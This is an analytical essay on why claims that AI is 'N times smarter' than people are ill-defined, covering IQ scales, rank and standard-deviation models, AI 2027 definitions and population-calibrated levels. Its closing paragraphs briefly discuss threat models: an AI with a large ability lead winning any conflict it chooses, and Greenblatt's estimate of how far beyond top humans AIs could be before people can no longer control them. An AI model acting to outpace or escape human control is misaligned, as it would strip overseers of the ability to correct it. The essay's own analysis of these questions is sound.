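All of these numbers are correct, so A's salesman can quote 60 and B's can quote 2. "Ten times smarter" is correct only as a comparison of leads, which depends on a third system, B's predecessor. If that predecessor had solved 20 problems, the ratio would be 2 instead of 10, even with A and B unchanged.

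Including cost can reverse the comparison. If A costs 30 times as much per hour to run as B, B writes five times as many correct programs per dollar. But A would still be the better choice for a customer who needs 80 problems solved, because it would cost half as much as B for that job.

Son's prediction also changes a great deal from one reading to another:

- On a test where people score 50%, no system can score 10,000 times as much.
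- Ten thousand times one person's output doesn't require superintelligence, because 10,000 people can produce it.
- Odds of 10,000 to 1 correspond to 1,600 Elo points. Chess engines probably already have such odds against ordinary players, but only at chess.
- As a resource equivalent in time, the claim means that ASI would do in an hour what takes a person 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. A machine no cleverer than a person could do that if it ran 10,000 times as fast.

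People can disagree for a long time without noticing that they mean different things by "times smarter". In the forum thread *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, one participant thought that even a twofold difference in intelligence between people would be extraordinary, while another spoke of factors of 10 to 1,000. Both could be right, because the first seems to have divided the highest score by the average score, and the other was comparing gaps, as in the argument about Magnus Carlsen's lead over the median chess player.

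### The "10x engineer" defence

In another thread, *Why do people think intelligence will be easy*, on the forum LessWrong, someone asked whether AI would be much less of a threat if its progress ran into diminishing returns at "10x average adult human intelligence". The reply was that the phrase doesn't mean anything, because intelligence has no natural units.

The critics objected that the phrase implies one number for the average adult and another, ten times as large, for the AI. They accepted comparisons of error rates over a large set of tasks, or of the time or money each task takes. But to turn these into a single figure for intelligence, someone has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts, and those choices determine the answer.

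Defenders of the phrase "ten times smarter" said that people say "10x" about many things without implying a measured quantity. A "10x engineer" is ideally ten times as productive as the average engineer, but the phrase often just means vastly more productive. People don't take it to mean ten times as intelligent, though an engineer who is noticeably more intelligent might produce ten times as much. Critics answered that intelligence has no natural measure comparable to the dollar value of an engineer's work to the company.

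The defence describes how people talk correctly, but it no longer claims that intelligence itself is multiplied, and a ratio of output can't easily be converted into a ratio of ability. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that some people do many times better than others at cognitive tasks, but that it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from general cognitive ability and how much from learning or other skills.

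The defence also changes the answer to the original question. If "10x" means ten times as productive, the ceiling applies to each copy of the AI, but its owner can run a thousand copies. Together they might produce 10,000 times as much as an average adult, so the ceiling offers little protection. If "10x" instead means thinking at a level that average adults can't reach no matter how many work together, productivity is the wrong measure.

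The same thread shows how easily people confuse these two meanings. One participant said that two robots are twice as smart as one. Another replied that Garry Kasparov had beaten the "world team" at chess, in a 1999 game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move. The first participant then separated the two meanings, saying that twice the money can obviously buy twice as many "IQ 150 thoughts per second" but probably can't buy a robot with an IQ of 300.

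Son's comparison with all of humanity has the same ambiguity, as does AI researcher Max Tegmark's description of AIs that are "smarter than all of humanity together" in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. We can add up people's output, but nobody knows how to add up their intelligence.

### Many kinds of ability

A more basic objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be multiplied. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system can do well in some environments and with some goals, and badly with others. There are a great many of both, and no single correct way to list or weight them. Someone could build a model of intelligence that gives a system a score of 3.56, but there would always be another,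 about as plausible, that gives a very different score.

The two philosophers reject what they call the linear model, which places all intelligent beings on one line from less to more intelligent. "Linear" refers to that line, not to a steady rate of progress. Predictions that intelligence will grow exponentially can also depend on the linear model, because charting that growth requires an axis for intelligence.

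Weights can matter a great deal even with only two tasks. Suppose an AI writes proofs 100 times as fast as a person but folds laundry at a tenth of a person's speed. This is the weighted geometric mean of the two ratios:

| Weight on proofs | Weight on laundry | The AI's overall multiple of a person |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50 |
| 50% | 50% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.2 |

The weights also determine which of the two is smarter, so the objection applies to rankings as well as multiples. It is weaker when one system is better at everything. If the AI were 100 times as fast at proofs and twice as fast at laundry, it would be between 2 and 100 times as fast overall, whatever the weights. Wang's "in every field" would avoid the problem of weights completely, because a system 1,000 times as good as people in each field would be 1,000 times as good overall with any weights. He would still need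 a unit for measuring ability in each field.

A single score leaves out less when different abilities are closely correlated. Among AI models, they are correlated fairly well. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number, accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores, although part of that is because some benchmarks are harder than others. This is a reason to trust a single score when comparing AI models on similar tests, but not when comparing them with people, whose strengths and weaknesses follow a different pattern. For example, Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that AI struggles with manual dexterity, while people have a very limited working memory.

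They also predict that people will keep some advantages over AI as long as the two have different architectures. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact that there are many kinds of ability. Adults and toddlers also have many kinds of ability, and adults are better at nearly all of them.

Arguments about the dangers of superintelligence may not need a single scale. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity and that more of it may not always bring more power. But they say that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and people are still far ahead of chimpanzees. A similar gap could open between AI and people. The gap between people and chimpanzees is obvious even though, as AI Impacts puts it, there is "no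 good global metric" for comparing different organisms.

The chimpanzee example shows that the argument doesn't need a number, only that AI be far ahead in the abilities that bring power. It doesn't show that such a gap will open. A petition against superintelligence, quoted by CBS News, also avoids multiples, defining superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Evaluators could check everything in this definition except "significantly" by ranking the AI and human results on each task.

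Arguments about amounts are different because they depend on what is being measured. For example, nobody can work out whether AI that stopped at ten times human intelligence would be safe until someone specifies which quantity is ten times greater.

### How to restate the claim

To make "N times smarter" checkable, a speaker has to name the task, the quantity that N multiplies, the level of success and the budget of time or money. If the comparison is with people, the speaker also has to specify which people, since a beginner and an expert can differ greatly.

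For the invented pair of systems, "A is 60 times smarter than B" can be restated as "A needs 4 minutes per problem to solve 80% of these 100 programming problems, and B needs 60 times as long." Anyone with access to both systems can test that by timing them. The restated claim also makes clear that the ratio applies only to these problems and this success rate.

Altman's formula could be restated as "With methods unchanged, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 9 points to a model's ECI score." If the next tenfold increase added only 3 points, that would be evidence against this claim.

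Son's prediction needs more work. One version would be "By 2035, an AI system given one day per problem will solve at least half of a published list of mathematics problems that would each take a professional mathematician 10,000 working days." Ten thousand working days is about 40 years, so the human times would have to be estimates. If Son didn't have mathematics in mind, he could choose another task. If a speaker won't accept any version of this kind, the number only adds emphasis, and "much smarter" would be just as informative.

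## Measuring distance beyond the human range

Forecasters often use IQ points or standard deviations of human ability to describe how far AI will surpass people. Both units are based on differences between people. There is no one to measure beyond the most able person, so the answer depends on how the forecaster extends the scale.

### What an IQ score records

The makers of an IQ test give it to a sample of people, rank the results, and assign scores so that the whole population would form a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone who outscores 84% of people is one standard deviation above the mean and gets 115, and someone who outscores 97.7% is two above and gets 130.

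IQ's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are both conventions. If the test's makers had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, IQs of 100 and 200 would be 500 and 1,167, so "twice the IQ" fails the invariance test. An IQ of zero would be a very low rank, 6.7 standard deviations below the mean, rather than an absence of intelligence. Early tests for children divided the age at which an average child performs equally well by the child's real age. But that was a ratio of ages, and it doesn't work for adults because their scores stop rising with age.

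Even the equal intervals are doubtful, because any ranking can be made to fit a bell curve. If ability results from many causes that add together, equal steps in IQ would add roughly equal amounts of ability. If the causes multiply instead, so that a serious shortage of one spoils the effect of the rest, each step would multiply ability by the same factor. The published scores would look the same in both cases.

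At high scores, there are also too few people to compare against. A sample of 2,000 should include about three people with IQs above 145 and probably nobody above 160. Among all 8 billion people, the top rank corresponds to an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 300 would mean outscoring all but one person in 10⁴⁰, which no test can establish, so any such score given to a machine comes from a formula.

### Ranks and standard deviations

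Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated how good AI might become in the first year after it takes over all of an AI company's research. His median guess is that effective compute (the training compute that would have given the same performance without better methods) would grow a millionfold. Some of that gain would go into running more copies of the AI at higher speed. The rest would improve the AI's quality, and he offers two models for this improvement.

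In the rank model, each tenfold increase improves the AI's rank within a profession by a factor of 20, for example from 1,000th best to 50th. Six tenfold increases improve it by a factor of 20⁶, or 64 million, nearly eight orders of magnitude. Once the AI is better than the best person, Greenblatt imagines extra Earths, each with its own members of the profession, and asks how many it would take to produce somebody as good.

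The table applies both models to an AI that starts as the 100th best in a profession of 2 million people. In the standard-deviation model, each tenfold increase adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability within the profession, or 7.2 over all six increases. The AI starts slightly below the best person, so it ends about 6 standard deviations above that person.

| Tenfold increases in effective compute | Rank model | Standard-deviation model |
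|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100th best | 100th best |
| 1 | 5th best | best of 3 Earths |
| 2 | best of 4 Earths | best of 3,000 Earths |
| 3 | best of 80 Earths | best of 15 million Earths |
| 6 | best of 640,000 Earths | best of 7 × 10²¹ Earths |

The models give roughly similar results after one step because both start within the human range. They diverge after that because each additional standard deviation improves a person's rank by a larger factor. In this profession, moving from the median to one standard deviation above it improves rank about threefold, from 1 million to about 300,000. Moving from three to four standard deviations improves it about 43-fold, from 2,700 to 63, and moving from six to seven improves it nearly 800-fold. A gain of 1.2 standard deviations improves rank 20-fold only between about the top 7% and the top 0.3%.

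If x is the number of tenfold increases and a is a constant, the share of people who are still better than the AI falls roughly like this:

rank model: 10^(−ax)

standard-deviation model: 10^(−(ax)²)

Squaring makes little difference over a short stretch and an enormous one over a long stretch.

Greenblatt suspects that the rank model is better around the level of top humans, because AI has taken longer to cross that range than the other model predicts. Above that range, he thinks the rank model predicts progress that is too slow, and he gives the board game Go as an example. He guesses that the best Go program anyone could now train with 10²⁵ calculations would be three to eight tenfold increases beyond the point where programs began to beat the best human. He expects that program to easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and perhaps from any number of Earths.

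How much this counts against the rank model depends on where in his range the program falls. Three tenfold increases would make it the best of 8,000 Earths, far short of a billion, while eight would make it the best of 26 billion. He also makes the stronger suggestion that no number of Earths would produce a match. That would refute the rank model wherever the program falls in his range, but nobody can test it.

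The standard-deviation model also fails if taken literally. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably ends 7 to 9 standard deviations above the median, but his forecast requires 11. The extra standard deviations therefore extrapolate some underlying cause of ability, which he assumes follows a bell curve among people, beyond the level any person could reach.

The figure of 1.2 is also very uncertain. Greenblatt drew on four comparisons:

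| Evidence | Standard deviations per tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that people take | about 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and mathematics contests | about 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, during its training | 2 to 4 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | 2 to 6 |

In the first row, the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, the American college admission test, to 1.9 on a calculus exam. The last row is based on a weak correlation between brain size and IQ. A brain one standard deviation (about 12%) larger than average goes with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. About 20 such increases would make a brain ten times as large, which gives a gain of 20 × 0.3 = 6 standard deviations. No human brain comes near that size, and larger brains may also be healthier, so Greenblatt relies mostly on the AI results.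 Across the table's estimates, six tenfold increases could add from 6 to 36 standard deviations.

### Fifty IQ points for every tenfold increase

A 2026 online estimate uses IQ points instead, equating a tenfold increase in effective compute with about 50 points (range 25 to 100). Going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would then take about 18 tenfold increases (range 9 to 36). The estimate's author doubts that anyone will achieve 18 soon. Conventional chips can become perhaps 100,000 times as efficient before they reach a physical limit on heat, and better algorithms might supply a similar factor. Together these would provide about ten of the 18 increases, and the other eight would have to come from more power and materials.

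The argument for the figure of 50 has three steps:

1. As effective compute grows, an AI's success on a benchmark follows a logistic curve when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of compute. Going from 10% to 90% takes about one tenfold increase on average.
2. In IQ tests built with item response theory, people's success on a question follows a logistic curve as IQ rises. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 50 points on average.
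3. So IQ behaves like the logarithm of effective compute, and 50 points match one tenfold increase.

The third step compares two widths that have different causes. A benchmark's curve is wider when its tasks vary more in difficulty, which can't affect the curve for a single question. If designers had made benchmarks with a narrower range of difficulty, the same reasoning would have given more IQ points per tenfold increase, even with the same AI models.

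One commenter objected that benchmark curves get their shape from how benchmarks are designed and selected. Scores can't exceed 100%, nobody publishes a benchmark that models have already mastered, and designers choose tasks hard enough to last for a while, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. The author replied that the logarithm gives the simplest description, because the curves are symmetrical and similar in width on a logarithmic axis but lopsided and very unequal on a linear one. That is a good reason to plot benchmark scores against the logarithm of compute, but it doesn't make the logarithm a unit of intelligence, since the scores would fit equally well if intelligence were any other increasing function of compute.

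Another commenter pointed out that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the amount of training data, not as its logarithm, and that some research finds a linear relationship between such prediction and test performance. The author answered that most smooth curves look straight over a short range. The author also argued that effective compute has grown about 100,000-fold in five years while AI has improved at a fast but fairly steady rate, which is consistent with a logarithmic relationship. This second argument assumes part of its conclusion, because calling the improvement steady requires already having a scale. The author later conceded that the comparison with IQ had been unjustified, because the most widely used IQ scales impose a bell curve and aren't logarithmic by construction, though a logarithmic model might still be passable within the human range.

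The most direct evidence suggests a lower figure. The TrackingAI project gives AI models IQ tests, including questions kept offline so that models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. Scores on the offline questions rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the middle of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. Effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year, so scores rose 15 to 20 points per tenfold increase, which is below the estimate's entire range. This is close to Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations, which would be 18 IQ points if a standard deviation within a profession equalled one in the general population. At 18 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, reaching IQ 1000 would take 50 such increases instead of 18.

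The author regards the TrackingAI result as a lower bound because AI models have uneven abilities, and the questions that are unusually hard for them lower their total score. That may be true, but uneven abilities also make a single IQ score a poor description of these models.

The scale is also hard to reconcile with human brains. At 50 points per tenfold increase, the 90 points between an IQ of 55 and one of 145 would correspond to a 60-fold difference in effective compute. But *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) notes that natural variation in brain size amounts to less than a twofold difference in neuron count. tickybob (2025) took up the same puzzle in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* ("OOM" stands for order of magnitude), and a commenter replied that theoretical computing power is a poor indicator of intelligence.

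The source of the 50-point estimate suggests that some brains may learn more efficiently, or devote more of their neurons to abstract thought. Either could be true, but then a person's "effective compute" can only be inferred from their IQ, so it can't be used as an independent check on the exchange rate.

### Definitions based on human gaps

Another way to define superhuman AI is to multiply the gap in ability between two people. "Twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median" is a ratio of differences, so it needs an interval scale but not a true zero. Stretching the upper part of the scale changes this ratio, so the definition is incomplete until someone chooses the scale.

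*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the scenario AI 2027, uses a definition of this kind for a "superintelligent AI researcher". This AI leads an AI that matches the best human researcher by twice as much as that second AI leads one that matches the company's median researcher. The paper explains "twice" in two ways in the same sentence, first as a lead two doublings larger than the best researcher's lead over the median, and then as a lead "2x greater in log space".

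Going twice the gap between the median and best researchers beyond the best is different from going one gap beyond and adding two doublings. Suppose the best researcher's work is worth five times the median researcher's. On a logarithmic scale, twice the gap means multiplying the best researcher's 5 by 5 two times, which gives 125 median researchers. One gap plus two doublings means multiplying that 5 by 5 and then by 4, which gives 100. A reader who took the gap as an ordinary difference would double the difference of 4, add the resulting 8 to the best researcher's 5, and get 13.

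Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation uses the logarithmic gap. In one of their cases, human researchers need 10 years of work at the 2025 pace to produce an AI equal to the median researcher, and 5 more to match the best, which raises total effort by a factor of 1.5. If each doubling of effort multiplies the value of the AI's work by a fixed amount, then crossing a gap twice as large as the one between the median and the best, on the logarithmic scale, requires multiplying total effort by 1.5 two more times. Total effort rises from 15 years to 33.75, so this last stage, beyond the best researcher, takes about 19 years.

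| Meaning of "twice the gap" | Value in median researchers | Further years of human research |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the ordinary difference | 13 | 4 |
| Two more doublings than the human gap | 100 | 17 |
| Twice the logarithmic gap | 125 | 19 |

The estimates in years assume that AI doesn't help with the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to do it much faster, but the choice of scale still affects the estimate of how much work there is.

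A later version, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), is more precise. It measures both gaps in standard deviations:

s(AI) − s(best human) = 2 × (s(best human) − s(median human))

To find an AI's position, one imagines an unlimited number of people produced by the same process as the real researchers, perhaps on parallel Earths, and looks up the AI's percentile among them on a bell curve. The model defines artificial superintelligence the same way, but for virtually all cognitive tasks, using the best human and the median professional. The earlier forecast had described superintelligence as "2x better", which could mean a multiple of performance.

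The precise version still depends on whether distance is measured in standard deviations or ranks. In a profession of 2 million, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median, so superintelligence would be 15 above it. In ranks, the best person is six tenfold steps above the median, and superintelligence would be twelve steps higher still. That would make it equal to the best person from a trillion Earths, who would be only about 9 standard deviations above the median.

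A larger profession also sets a higher bar for superintelligence, because the best of 2 million people is further above the median than the best of 2,000. To avoid this, AI Futures Project imagines that everyone who took the SAT had trained for the task, and uses the median of that group. This makes the bar more uniform between professions, but nobody has actually trained such a group, so forecasters have to estimate its median.

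### Levels calibrated against the world population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose comparing AI with everyone alive instead of with whichever volunteers or experts took a particular test. They use separate scales for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. On each scale, the level of a question depends on p, the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

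level = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, a question that everybody can answer is at level 0, one that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. This resembles Greenblatt's rank model, but the reference group is humanity instead of a profession.

Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate p. The model receives the question, the success rate in a group that took the test, and descriptions of that group and the target population. To check the method, they gave models the results of a subgroup, such as younger people, and had them predict the results of everyone who took the test.

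On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the language models' predictions were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when the subgroup's own success rate was used as the prediction. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the models' predictions were wrong by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true rates was about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates, so the adjustment seems to have made the TIMSS results worse. Neither check covers the much larger step from test-takers to the whole world, for which there are no true rates to compare against.

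The results also show that levels on different scales aren't yet comparable. The questions already had levels, which a language model had assigned from written descriptions on the assumption that each step made success ten times rarer. When Romero and colleagues compared these levels with their estimates of p, the base came out very differently from one ability to another:

| Ability | Fitted base |
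|---|---|
| Handling a large volume of material | 32 |
| Attention | 17 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Comprehension | about 1 |

Moving up one level therefore makes success 32 times rarer on the volume scale but hardly rarer on the comprehension scale. An AI at level 4 on both scales would not be equally far above ordinary people in each. Romero and colleagues recommend adjusting the levels to correct this.

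They describe the corrected levels as a ratio scale. This is right for rarity among a fixed population, because changing the base multiplies every level by the same number and zero always means that everybody succeeds. Level 4 is twice level 2 in any base. But in base 10, level 2 means that one person in 100 succeeds and level 4 means that one in 10,000 does, and it doesn't follow that the second person has twice the ability of the first. Level zero doesn't mean no ability either, since an AI can fail a question that every person gets right.

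The size of the population also limits the scale. With 8 billion people and a base of 10, a question that exactly one person can answer is at level 9.9. If nobody can answer it, p is zero and the level is infinite. Population levels could make a claim like "above 99% of people" much more reliable than it is now, but they can't show how far apart two AI systems are once both outperform everyone.

### Steady or explosive

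A hypothetical AI learns a board game over five years. Its Bradley-Terry strength, which determines its odds of winning, grows tenfold each year. The human champion has a strength of 1.

| Year | Strength | Rating compared with the champion's | Expected score against the champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −800 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.1 | −400 | 9% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 10 | +400 | 91% |
| 5 | 100 | +800 | 99% |

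The same games produced three charts with different shapes. On a linear chart of strength, the line is almost flat for the first three years and rises steeply in the fifth, which adds nine times as much as all the earlier progress. On a logarithmic chart, or a chart of ratings, the AI improves by the same amount every year. On a chart of scores against the champion, the line rises fastest in the middle and then slows.

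Logarithmic charts can also hide how much more compute an improvement takes. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* discusses well-known charts of language models' prediction errors, which fall in a straight line as compute grows. Both axes are logarithmic and cropped so that the line runs from corner to corner. On one chart, halving the error takes a million times as much compute.

The choice of axis matters even more for prediction. Repeating the last year's gain in strength adds another 90 and gives a forecast of 190 for year 6, while repeating the last year's gain in rating adds another 400 points and gives a forecast strength of 1,000. The results of future games can show which forecast was better, but they can't show whether progress is "explosive" or "steady", because both descriptions are consistent with the same results.

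Time horizons measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. If AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, no finite horizon can describe it. AI Futures Project therefore prefers a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date to one that keeps doubling at a constant rate. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, switching to constant doubling delays the forecast for full automation of coding by about five years, to 2034. An infinite horizon would mean only that people no longer did better than AI at tasks of any length, not that AI had infinite ability.

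Rescaling the capability axis doesn't change a forecast of when AI will overtake people at a named task, as long as the order of the scores stays the same. In the invented series, the AI matches the champion in year 3 on every chart. AI Futures Project has a milestone of this kind, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasts in dollars, hours or numbers of copies don't change either, because they have their own units.

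The 50-point estimate leads to a warning. Its author argues that an AI 100 points ahead of its opponents could reliably find problems that it can solve and they can't, and so win any conflict whose terms it chooses. At 50 points a year, an AI would gain that lead in two years. The timing depends on the disputed exchange rate, but the warning depends only on a large enough lead at the relevant problems, not on an IQ of 1000 or a ratio of IQs.

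Greenblatt's forecast has both robust and fragile parts. He expects the year of automated research to end with the equivalent of 20 million AI workers thinking at 200 times human speed, or the labour of 4 billion people. If each AI worker at least matches the best human experts, together they would outcompete humanity at most intellectual work, whichever model of quality is right.

His view of whether people could control them depends more on how far above the best humans they are. He thinks people probably couldn't control AIs 6 standard deviations above the best humans at that scale and speed, but that 4 might just be manageable with strict limits on both and a great deal of human checking. Six tenfold increases reach 6 standard deviations in his standard-deviation model but only about 2 in the rank model.
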